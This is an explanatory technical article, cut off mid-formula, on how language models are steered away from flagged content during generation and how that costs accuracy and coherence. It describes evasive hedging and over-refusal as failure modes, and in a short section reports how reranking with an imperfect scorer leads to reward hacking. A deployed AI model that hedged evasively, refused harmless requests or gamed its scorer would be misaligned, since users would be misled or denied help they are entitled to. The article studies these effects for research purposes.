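# What steering a language model away from flagged content costs in accuracy and coherence

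## How a model is steered away from flagged content as it writes

Steering a language model means changing what it writes during generation, without retraining it. Developers do this to keep out flagged content, which is text that a list, a classifier or a policy marks as something the model should not produce. Examples include slurs, instructions for violence, passages from copyrighted books, and phrases that readers are tired of.

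Every method changes what the model would otherwise have written. The new text may be just as good, or it may be false, vague, illogical or garbled. The evidence on how often these problems occur is uneven.

### From scores to words

A language model writes in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A program picks one token from this distribution and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text.

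This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens and the unfinished sentence "The old king died of". The last two columns of the table show what happens when someone interferes with the word "poison".

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit of "poison" lowered by 2 | "Poison" banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 3 | 65.7% | 20.6% | 0% |
| fever | 2 | 24.2% | 56.0% | 70.5% |
| grief | 1 | 8.9% | 20.6% | 25.9% |
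| cheese | −1 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "poison" as the king's cause of death every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks something else in about one run out of three. A temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The program divides all the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "poison" to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 47%.

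Most systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended reasoning settings for Qwen3, a family of open models, as temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. With those settings, only "poison" (84%) and "fever" (16%) remain in the toy example.

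In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) recommend treating decoding as two decisions: first choose a distribution over possible next tokens, then choose a token from it. Much of steering happens at the first decision. But each chosen token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so a single substitution can change everything after it.

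### Ways of steering

The crudest method is a logit bias, a fixed number added to a token's score before softmax. The fourth column of the table shows a bias of −2. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token, and *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) used that value in its study of overused phrases. The method needs only access to the logits or an interface that accepts biases. It applies at every step, whatever the context, and it acts on tokens rather than words. *Antislop* points out that if a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with the token "cat". A bias can also be positive. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) counted which tokens are typical of the desired kind of text and gave them a fixed bonus, but only among candidates that the model already ranked as likely.

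MemFree, a blocklist filter, checks at each step whether the chosen token would complete a run of words found in its blocklist. If it would, the filter moves to the next-ranked token and checks again (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*). It needs only the ranked tokens and the blocklist, not a second model. However, it acts late, when the model has already written most of the flagged phrase.

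*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how that lateness can produce wrong code, using a related filter that restricts code to functions that exist. In its example, a programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, needs the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely completion is `matrix_rank` (57.44%), which that version no longer has. The second most likely, `linalg.matrix_rank` (19.21%), is correct. The filter allows the token "matrix" because other valid functions begin the same way, then blocks "rank". The text now reads `matrix_`, and the most likely continuation the filter allows is "power", which gives a real function that does a different job. The filter raises the probability of this wrong completion from 0.20% to 57.70%.

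Classifier-guided decoding uses a prediction instead of the list. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to estimate from an unfinished text how likely the finished text was to have a wanted property. They trained it on unfinished texts labelled by whether the complete versions had that property. The program multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the classifier gives the king's story a 10% chance of ending acceptably after "poison" and 90% after any other token. The probability of "poison" then falls to 18%, and that of "fever" rises to 58%. The method needs the model's output probabilities and a classifier fast enough to score many candidates at every step (Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most likely).

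Methods combine the two numbers in different ways. ARGS adds a weighted safety score to each leading candidate's probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), which has ARGS among the methods it is compared with, drops every token whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and keeps the proportions among the rest. Einbinder and colleagues designed it to limit unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to answers that would have been acceptable anyway.

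Expert and anti-expert decoding uses additional language models to steer the main one. In *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the expert was further trained on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, and the anti-expert on toxic comments. At each step the program subtracts the anti-expert's scores from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a strength setting and adds the result to the main model's logits. If the two differ only on "poison", which the expert scores one point lower, a strength of 2 reproduces the fourth column of the table. The extra models must share the main model's vocabulary, but they can be small, and about 650 toxic comments were enough training data for a substantial effect. The method doesn't require access to the main model's weights. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through an interface that exposed only the 100 most probable tokens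 at each step. Wei and colleagues tested a variant that needs no second model. It runs the main model again with the flagged passage as input and subtracts a share of the resulting scores.

Reranking, also known as best-of-n, doesn't change the individual steps. The model writes several complete answers, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the top one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this requires no extra training of the model and works with almost any model. It also doesn't need the logits, but it requires a scorer and the computing time for n answers. With four attempts at the king's sentence, the chance that at least one avoids "poison" is 81%. Safety pipelines often use two scorers. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a safety model removes some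 answers and a reward model ranks the rest.

Reranking chooses among candidates that the unsteered model wrote, so the risk lies in the selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports from earlier work that, with an imperfect scorer, quality tends to rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the same scorer either to reweight single tokens or to rank short blocks of text. Ranking blocks falls between classifier guidance and reranking, and each round continues from the best block of the previous one.

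Backtracking waits until flagged text has appeared, then returns to an earlier point and generates a different continuation. The sampler that Paech and colleagues built watches for a complete banned phrase, goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. It can therefore ban "catatonic" without blocking other words that start with "cat". At less than full strength, the sampler lets a phrase through when the alternatives are much less likely, so a user who requests an essay about tapestries can still get the word "tapestry". In the PyTorch case, the method of Li and colleagues responds to the blocked "rank" by going back to "matrix" and cutting its probability from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the model nearly always chooses something else there. Backtracking requires stored probabilities from earlier steps, and it slows generation. Paech and colleagues measured slowdowns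 of 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the banned list. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) instead trains the model to emit special markers that begin a correction of its own text. Because this is partly retraining, its costs may differ from those of a sampler that leaves the model unchanged.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes layer by layer before it produces logits. A change at one layer affects everything computed after it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small auxiliary network to split the activations of Phi-3 Mini, a compact Microsoft model, into 24,576 features. They asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, noted which features were active while it refused, and tested which of those raised refusal rates when held at a high value. The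 method requires full access to the model's internals, which outside users of most commercial models do not have.

Developers also have to choose how strongly to steer the model. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) write in *In-Distribution Steering* that a single fixed strength gives either too little control or damaged coherence. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervene at the last possible point, just before the logits, and still have to guard against what they call oversteering.

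### Retraining, prompting and blocking

Developers have other ways to keep flagged content from users, and products often combine them with steering. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), separates control during generation from training and prompt engineering. Retraining changes the model's weights, so it affects every later conversation until someone trains the model again. A prompt changes only the input, so if an operator tells the model not to reproduce song lyrics, the result depends on how well the model follows instructions. Paech and colleagues note that listing forbidden words in a prompt has limited effect and can backfire.

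Blocking is easier to confuse with steering, since both may use the same classifier. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, has an optional filter that compares a suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. Einbinder and colleagues observe that this kind of filter does not determine what the model should write instead. Steering does, so reranking counts as steering because it gives the user a different answer.

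Losses in accuracy or coherence from steering are harder for users to notice than a missing answer, because a steered answer looks like any other and users never see the version it replaced.

### The costs, and how researchers measure them

Subtle falsehoods are the hardest errors to spot when a model is steered away from flagged content. Suppose a cleaning guide should read "Mixing bleach and ammonia releases a toxic gas", but a filter has banned "toxic", so the model writes "releases a mild gas". The sentence is fluent and on topic, but a reader who believes it could get hurt.

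In evasive hedging, the model avoids a question without openly refusing to answer it. For example, a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and the model replies that medicines affect people differently and that caution is always wise, but gives no number. In over-refusal, the model openly declines a harmless request.

Steering can cause a reasoning error by changing a single word. For example, a problem might ask how many rounds a soldier has left if he carries five magazines of 12 rounds and fires 20. The correct answer is 40. If steering pushes the model from "fires" to "finds", it may write "5 × 12 = 60, he finds 20, so he has 80", which is wrong even though each step follows from the one before.

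Steering can make text incoherent in ways any reader would notice, as in "The battle ended when the the soldiers put down their, their downs." When Paech and colleagues banned thousands of tokens outright, the output had similar problems, with severe repetition and errors of spelling and grammar.

Different measures detect different losses in quality. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Researchers usually read a low value as a sign of fluency, although Yang and Klein found that Shakespeare's own couplets scored far worse than GPT-2's. In human ratings, people judge the output directly, often by comparing two texts. Liu and colleagues had three crowdworkers per pair choose the less toxic, the more fluent and the more topical continuation. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects with multiple-choice questions. GSM8K requires the model to write out answers to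 school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a common misconception, so a model that repeats the misconception gets them wrong. Claim-by-claim fact checking splits a longer answer into single statements, compares each with a reliable source and reports the share that the source supports.

Researchers compare these results with the suppression rate, the share of flagged content that a method removes relative to the unsteered model. A method that removes very little flagged content usually reduces accuracy and coherence very little, so comparisons between methods are most useful when their suppression rates are close.

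None of the scores used for steering measures truth. A toxicity classifier is trained on examples of toxic and non-toxic text, and both sets contain true and false sentences. Nothing in that training teaches it to score "releases a toxic gas" above "releases a mild gas" even when the gas is toxic, and it may well favour the second. Einbinder and colleagues note that any intervention can harm properties outside the safety objective, naming helpfulness, coherence and style, and accuracy belongs on that list too. More careful optimisation does not remove the problem, because a method that raises the safety score more efficiently still has nothing to keep the text accurate except whatever influence the original model retains.

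The usual checks can also miss the loss. In the bleach example, the suppression rate rises, perplexity hardly changes and the model refuses nothing. O'Brien and colleagues found something similar in a real model. Steering lowered its accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but it refused none of the benchmark questions, so counting refusals on those tests would not have revealed the damage.

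## What theory predicts about the cost

A ban on a single token is the simplest case of steering, and its effect on the other tokens follows from arithmetic.

### How a ban redistributes probability

Suppose a user asks what Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, and a blocklist covers the correct answer, "dynamite". For simplicity, assume each possible answer is one token. The program sets the probability of "dynamite" to zero and renormalises the other probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1. The other answers had a total probability of 0.20, so each becomes five times as likely.

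| Answer | Unsteered | "Dynamite" banned | Logit bias of −2 on "dynamite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dynamite (true) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 |
| gelignite (false) | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| gunpowder (false) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The ban raises the chance of a false answer from 17% to 85%. With the milder logit bias, sampling still produces "dynamite" about a third of the time, but greedy decoding now produces "gelignite" every time, as it does under the ban.

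KL divergence measures the size of such a change. For an original distribution p and a steered distribution q, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log [q(y) / p(y)]

The KL divergence of the steered model from the original is the average, over the texts the steered model writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely steering made them. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. A ban makes every remaining answer more likely by the same factor, 1/Z, where Z is the probability the original model gave to all the remaining answers together, so the divergence is −log Z. In the Nobel example, this is −log 0.20, or 1.61 nats, compared with 0.47 for the bias of −2. Banning a token that the model gave only a 1% chance produces a divergence of 0.01 nats.

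Einbinder and colleagues prove that renormalising is the smallest change that excludes a given set of tokens. The divergence from the original of any distribution that avoids those tokens equals −log Z, where Z is the original probability of the allowed tokens, plus its divergence from the renormalised distribution. The second term is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Making the model answer "I'm not sure" every time would also exclude the tokens, but the divergence would be 3.51 nats instead of 1.61. Changing the model as little as possible therefore means favouring a likely falsehood over an unlikely admission of ignorance.

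Suppressing a correct answer tends to produce a similar wrong answer rather than silence. The next most likely tokens usually fit the same place in the sentence, such as another explosive or another date, and renormalising keeps their proportions. "I'm not sure" becomes the most likely response only if the model already preferred it to the wrong answers, which is unlikely when the model knows the right answer and has had no reason to express doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which leaves such admissions with little probability for renormalising to scale up.

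### Single tokens and whole texts

Operators usually care about complete answers. The least disruptive way to get an acceptable one is to remove the flagged texts from the model's distribution over complete texts and renormalise the rest. Masking, which bans tokens one step at a time, generally produces a different distribution.

Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The model chooses opening A with probability 0.9, but only 1% of its endings from there are acceptable. It chooses opening B with probability 0.1, and 90% of those endings are acceptable. Acceptable texts that start with A have a total probability of 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.09, so conditioning on the whole text being acceptable chooses A about 9% of the time. Masking still chooses A 90% of the time, because both openings have acceptable endings and so neither is banned. After A, it forces the model into endings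 that originally had a 1% probability. If each ending is a single token, whole-text conditioning diverges from the original model by 2.31 nats and masking by 4.16, even though masking makes the smallest possible change at every step.

The wrong PyTorch function in the earlier example arose in this way, and most of the theory comes from similar work on forcing output into a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, write the correct rule for choosing the next token as

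steered probability ∝ model's probability × c

where c is the chance that the model, if it went on freely from that token, would finish with a valid text. Masking replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a string of binary digits ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. About half of the runs began with 0, and from there the only permitted text was 00000, which the unsteered model would almost never have written. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model with no preferences at all. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

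Unlike a grammar, which excludes nearly all text, a blocklist excludes very little. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof for a case closer to a blocklist, in which only one text is banned. For example, if all strings of three binary digits are equally likely and 111 is banned, each of the other seven should rise from 12.5% to 14.3%. But a filter that checks token by token allows 1 and then 11, since both can still end acceptably, and intervenes only at the last digit. The string 110 then receives all of the banned string's probability and rises to 25%, while the other six stay at 12.5%. This distortion occurs even with a perfect verifier, a program that always correctly determines whether an unfinished text can still end acceptably. A filter that stops a copyrighted passage only at its final word should likewise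 shift the most probability to a near copy of the passage.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes the problem to masking keeping an opening even when its most probable continuations are all errors. Developers accept this because exact conditioning requires the total probability of every valid continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical to compute. Generating complete texts and discarding the bad ones is also exact, but it can take very long. If only one string of 20 binary digits is acceptable and all such strings are equally likely, the formulas of Botta and colleagues give about 21 million model calls for that method and 40 for token-by-token checking.

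Park and colleagues offer a compromise called ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability was lost to invalid continuations and lowers its estimate of c for that sample's openings. They prove that it converges on the correct distribution, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

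The exact method is often practical for flagged content. If 95% of a model's answers to a prompt are acceptable, generating answers until one passes takes 1.05 attempts on average, and the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.05 nats from the model's original one. The method is slow when the model would nearly always write something flagged, and it needs a reliable check of the finished answer. The program also can't show the user text as the model writes it.

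### Reweighting by a score

The classifier in *FUDGE* supplies an estimate of the factor that masking leaves out. With perfect predictions, the method would reproduce whole-text conditioning exactly. Many later methods use exponential reweighting instead:

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(λ · r(y))

Here r(y) is the score of text y and λ is the strength of steering. This formula is the exact solution to the problem of maximizing the average score minus a penalty of 1/λ per nat of divergence. The logit bias is a special case. If "dynamite" scores −1 and every other answer scores 0, a strength of 2 produces the last column of the Nobel table, and an unlimited strength produces the ban.

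Applying the formula exactly to complete answers requires summing over every possible continuation at every step, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe as computationally prohibitive in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Methods therefore apply it token by token with an estimate of the final score, and the exponential can magnify errors in that estimate. Einbinder and colleagues show that if the estimates are off by up to η, the steered probability of some set of tokens can be wrong by as much as tanh(λη/2), which is 46 percentage points when the strength λ is 10 and η is 0.1. With their own threshold filter, an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold, so the filter is less sensitive to errors when few tokens score close to the threshold, and possibly more sensitive when many do.

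Reranking avoids token-level estimates by scoring complete texts. Its divergence from the unsteered model also has a simple ceiling:

D ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For ten candidates this is 1.40 nats, and for a hundred it is 3.62. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, and that the gap can be large. Researchers had long treated it as exact. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates it writes. The formula is close to exact when repeated answers are rare among the candidates, as they usually are with long texts.

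In the Nobel example, suppose the scorer penalises "dynamite" and treats the other three answers alike. Best-of-10 then returns "dynamite" only when all ten candidates are "dynamite", which happens 11% of the time. It returns a false answer 76% of the time, and its output distribution diverges from the original by 1.12 nats. Scoring complete answers avoids the distortion caused by masking, but it doesn't prevent the shift towards false alternatives.

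The ceiling applies to an answer of any length, whereas the change caused by token bans grows with each ban an answer encounters. Five bans that each leave 20% of the probability in place move an answer 8.05 nats from the original. But the ceiling also limits how much flagged content can be suppressed. If 99% of a model's answers to some prompt are flagged, all ten candidates will be flagged in 90% of cases, and the user will receive a flagged answer.

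### False alarms over a long answer

A filter that checks every token has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly rejects one harmless token in a thousand, and the errors are independent. In an answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one unnecessary intervention is 39%. If the filter wrongly rejects one in a hundred, the chance is over 99%. Small biases in the probabilities also compound. If every token in a 500-token text comes out 1% too likely, the whole text is about 145 times too likely. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) finds that this kind of amplification can make standard decoding fail catastrophically, even when the verifier's errors seem harmless. It proposes a sampler that sometimes backtracks at random, and proves that this sampler is more robust to verifier errors.

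Einbinder and colleagues prove that false alarms need not accumulate if the predictions are good enough. Let V be the probability that the unsteered model, continuing from the current point, ends with an acceptable answer. Their filter rejects any token that would take V below a threshold c. Some answers dip below c along the way and would still have ended acceptably, and these are the ones that the filter changes unnecessarily. As a share of all acceptable answers, they amount to at most

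c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

where p is the probability that the unsteered model answers the prompt acceptably. (For a collection of prompts, the second factor is an average.) With p at 0.95, the bound is 5.3% for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.6% for a threshold of 0.1. The length of the answer does not appear in it.

The proof tracks the current odds that the answer will end up flagged, divided by those odds at the start. This ratio begins at 1, and among answers that end acceptably, its expected next value always equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. When p is 0.95, the odds of a flagged answer start at 1 to 19. V falls below 0.5 only if those odds grow more than 19-fold, so the chance of this happening to an acceptable answer is at most 1 in 19, or 5.3%.

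The bound is most useful for prompts that are already fairly safe. If p is 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. A threshold of 0.1 lowers the bound to 11%, but it also guarantees little protection. Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never makes acceptable answers less likely, and that their probability is at least the threshold c, but few operators would be satisfied with a minimum of 0.1.

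All of this assumes that V is the true probability at every step. A real system has only a trained classifier's estimate, so the fair-game argument can fail. Einbinder and colleagues instead calibrate the threshold using example answers. They collect acceptable answers from the unsteered model, record the lowest estimate of V along each, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those lowest values fall below it. With 999 calibration answers and a target of 5%, at most 49 can fall below. The average rate of unnecessary interventions on new answers is then at most 5%, however poor the classifier is, and in the trials the measured rate stayed close to the target. However, a poor classifier weakens protection because it forces the threshold down.

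The calibrated guarantee requires new prompts and answers to resemble those in the calibration set, so it may not hold if users start asking different things. It also counts interventions without measuring their effects, so replacing "big" with "large" counts as much as replacing "dynamite" with "gelignite".

### Change and error

KL divergence has the same limitation, since it doesn't measure whether the remaining answers are true. Suppose that in the earlier sentence about bleach and ammonia, the model's candidates for the missing word in "releases a … gas" are "toxic" at 0.80, "poisonous" at 0.12, "noxious" at 0.05 and "harmful" at 0.03. Banning "toxic" produces a divergence of 1.61 nats, the same as banning "dynamite" did, but here every remaining answer is true.

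Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that a model has largely kept its abilities. This is justified when the divergence is very small. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can rise by at most the square root of half the divergence. At 0.01 nats, the rate of false answers can therefore rise by at most 7 percentage points. The bound rules out almost nothing at 1.61 nats, where the limit is 90 points.

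Results from grammar-constrained models also show that a distribution closer to the model's own need not give better answers, because masking can distort the distribution severely and still, by luck, favour the right answer. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B, a small open model, with masking and with ASAp, which stays closer to the model's distribution. On one string-processing problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct programs and masking gave 12. On another, ASAp converged slowly and gave 69, while masking gave 363. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same problems, and Park and colleagues report no strong effect on solving tasks.

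Quality can also fall while the score rises. Khalaf and colleagues explain why reranking with an imperfect scorer tends to improve answers at first and then make them worse. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to be one whose score is too high, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize. They prove that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. When it turns downwards, the score and the divergence keep rising. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) finds that best-of-n can still have this problem when success means winning pairwise comparisons, and proposes a variant that provably removes it. The guarantee applies to the quality those comparisons measure, which may not include factual accuracy.

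### Helpfulness under activation steering

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) analyse activation steering with an added vector of adjustable strength r. They directly bound helpfulness, which they define as the probability of answering a question correctly. They define alignment as the probability of wanted responses minus that of unwanted ones.

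Their first theorem gives a minimum level of alignment, which rises roughly in proportion to r at first and then levels off towards its maximum of 1. It assumes that the vector cleanly separates wanted from unwanted answers. The second theorem gives a maximum level of helpfulness. If the unsteered model answers correctly with probability P₀, the tightest version of the bound is

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + k²r²/2)]

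where k reflects how much noise the vector adds to the scores of unrelated answers. For small r, the loss grows with the square of the strength. Doubling the strength therefore roughly doubles the gain in alignment and quadruples the loss in helpfulness, which favours gentle steering. With P₀ at 0.8 and k at 0.5, the maximum is 78% at a strength of 1, 69% at 2.5 and 23% at 10.

Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on two versions of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. They steered the version without safety training towards harmless and non-racist responses, and the chat version towards harmful and racist ones. The curves had the predicted shapes. At a steering strength of 2.5, alignment scores had changed sign, while the probability of correct answers on MMLU had fallen only moderately. Results on programming problems also peaked near zero strength. The numerical values fit the theory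 less well. Fitting the alignment curves required a slope of 0.5 to 3, whereas estimates from direct measurements inside the model were 0.1 to 0.4. The helpfulness bound was also well above its tightest version in the experiments, so it limits how well a steered model can perform but doesn't predict how much performance it will lose.

The second theorem assumes that steering adds random noise to the leading candidate answers, helping a correct one about as often as it hurts. Wolf and colleagues expect this for questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, such as a law question put to a model steered away from racism. But if a model is steered away from talk of poisons and asked which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, the steering may consistently push against the correct answer. At low strengths, accuracy could then fall in proportion to the steering strength instead of its square,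 which would remove the advantage of gentle steering on the questions where accuracy matters most for safety.

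## Experiments on fluency and coherence: banned words and toxicity classifiers

Theory predicts how far a ban moves a model's probabilities, but experiments are needed to show whether the resulting prose is worse. One of the clearest results comes from tests with very long lists of banned words.

### Thousands of banned phrases

Paech and colleagues tested bans on Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They had it write 2,000 pieces from Reddit creative writing prompts, then compared its word frequencies with those of human writers. Gemma used the character name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers did, and phrases such as "heart hammered against his ribs" over 1,000 times as often. The researchers put the most overused words and phrases into lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. Gemma then wrote 1,000 new pieces for each method and list length,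 and GPT-5 graded them for grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality.

Gemma scored 67.8 out of 100 without steering. Its score fell to 28 when a logit bias of −100 was used to ban the list of 8,000 patterns. Paech and colleagues call this method unusable even with 2,000 patterns. With their backtracking sampler, which removed all of the listed patterns, Gemma scored higher than it did unsteered.

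A token ban blocks everything that begins with the same token, as with "cat" and "catatonic", so banning a phrase also blocks its first word in other contexts. In the published settings for the 2,000-pattern list, half of the entries are pairs or triples of words. Banning "heart hammered" removes "heart" from every story, including one about a cardiologist. Many of the single-word entries are also ordinary words, such as "leaned", "nodded" and "whispered", which most of the 67 models in the study overuse. With thousands of opening tokens banned, the model often has to continue with its fifth or tenth choice.

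Backtracking leaves "heart" available because the sampler acts only after the complete phrase appears. It then multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. A second safeguard, min-p sampling, discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the earlier example of an essay about tapestries, the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next best token, "Mural", 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely, which is below the example's 10% cutoff, so min-p discards it and "Tapestry" stays. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them whenever the prompt asked for them.

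Enforcing the bans during generation cuts speed by 69% to 96%, so the same amount of text takes about 3 times as long with 1,000 patterns and 25 times as long with 8,000. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst-case values, and part of the slowdown comes from software that checks for banned phrases only after generating a whole chunk of text. They also trained the bans into Gemma's weights, which avoids the slowdown. The retrained models used 83% to 92% fewer banned patterns, and their writing scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. The MMLU and GSM8K results cover only retrained models, so the experiment doesn't show how token bans or backtracking affect accuracy.

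Clichés are also easy to replace. Almost any other name works as well as "Elara", but the best alternative to "dynamite" or "toxic" may make the sentence false. Removing clichés could even raise the score directly, since GPT-5 was grading repetition and overall quality. The experiment is good evidence that banning thousands of tokens ruins a story and that backtracking can avoid this when good alternatives exist. It is weak evidence about unsafe text, which Paech and colleagues leave to future work, along with a check by human raters. Blocklists of copyrighted passages are an even harder case, because they can stop a model from stating facts.

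### A fixed bias that raised accuracy

Token bans do damage, but other fixed changes to the logits can improve accuracy. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned a separate bias for each of the about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024. They applied the same biases at every step. Accuracy on 5,000 competition problems from MATH rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, more than the margin of error. Accuracy on 45 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, also rose, from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that is only three more correct answers.

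To learn the biases, the researchers had the model answer training problems and checked each final answer automatically. For each token, they estimated how often an answer would be correct if that token appeared at a random point in it. The estimate gives extra weight to occurrences that the model had assigned a low probability, because rare tokens would otherwise hardly count. The bias is the logarithm of this estimate, with some smoothing for tokens with little data.

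The most negative of the resulting biases was about −0.00025, compared with the −100 used to ban a token, and only 1.3% of the tokens had a bias that stood out from the rest. The favoured tokens included digits, mathematical delimiters and a string that ends the answer. The mildly disfavoured ones belonged to restatements of the question, tutorial-style asides and leftover web page text. So the gain came from cleaner, more direct answers. Cohen and colleagues note that a fixed bias cannot supply the reasoning itself.

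This bias was fitted to correct answers, unlike a safety list, so the result doesn't suggest that suppressing flagged words would improve accuracy. In a second trial, the researchers fitted biases that favoured short answers. At a moderate strength, chosen to preserve accuracy on validation problems, the Llama model's answers to MATH problems shrank from an average of 941 tokens to 864. At higher strengths, the model began to stop too early and accuracy fell. Because the bias is the same in every context, it can suppress necessary checks along with padding, just as a ban on the word "toxic" blocks safety warnings as well as insults.

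### How toxicity steering changes the probabilities

Classifiers can take context into account. Much of the evidence on how far they reduce fluency dates from 2020 to 2023, when researchers were trying to keep GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from producing insults and slurs. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives and had no training in following instructions or declining requests, so these results are more useful as history than as a measure of how much steering degrades a current assistant's output.

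PPLM (plug and play language models) steers a model by changing its activations. At each step, a small classifier uses the activations to predict how toxic the text is. The program calculates which small change to the activations would lower that prediction fastest, makes the change, and repeats this several times. The model then computes its next-token distribution from the altered activations. A KL divergence penalty discourages large departures from the original distribution.

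GeDi, short for generative discriminator, uses a second, smaller language model that can estimate the probability of a text in two ways, as a toxic comment and as a non-toxic one. If a text is four times as likely as a toxic comment, and the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives it a 20% chance of being non-toxic. GeDi makes this estimate for every possible next token and combines it with the main model's probability:

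steered probability ∝ model's probability × sᵂ

Here s is the estimated chance that the text with that token added is non-toxic, and W is the strength. The default strength is 30, which magnifies small differences in s. A token with an s of 0.99 keeps 74% of its weight and one with an s of 0.90 keeps 4%, although both are very probably harmless.

DExperts, the expert and anti-expert method of Liu and colleagues, has the formula

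steered distribution = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where z stands for the main model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's, z⁻ for the anti-expert's, and α for the strength. This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the expert and the anti-expert give it. For toxicity they set α to 2, so a token that the anti-expert finds five times as likely as the expert does keeps 1/25 of its weight. The program first discards tokens outside the main model's own top-p set. The extra models can therefore reorder plausible words but cannot bring in implausible ones.

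Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, uses a scorer to rate the text with each candidate token added. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trained a small version of GPT-2 on 2 million comments with toxicity labels between 0 and 1. It learned to predict a comment's final label from any unfinished part of it. The steered distribution is

softmax(z + βρ)

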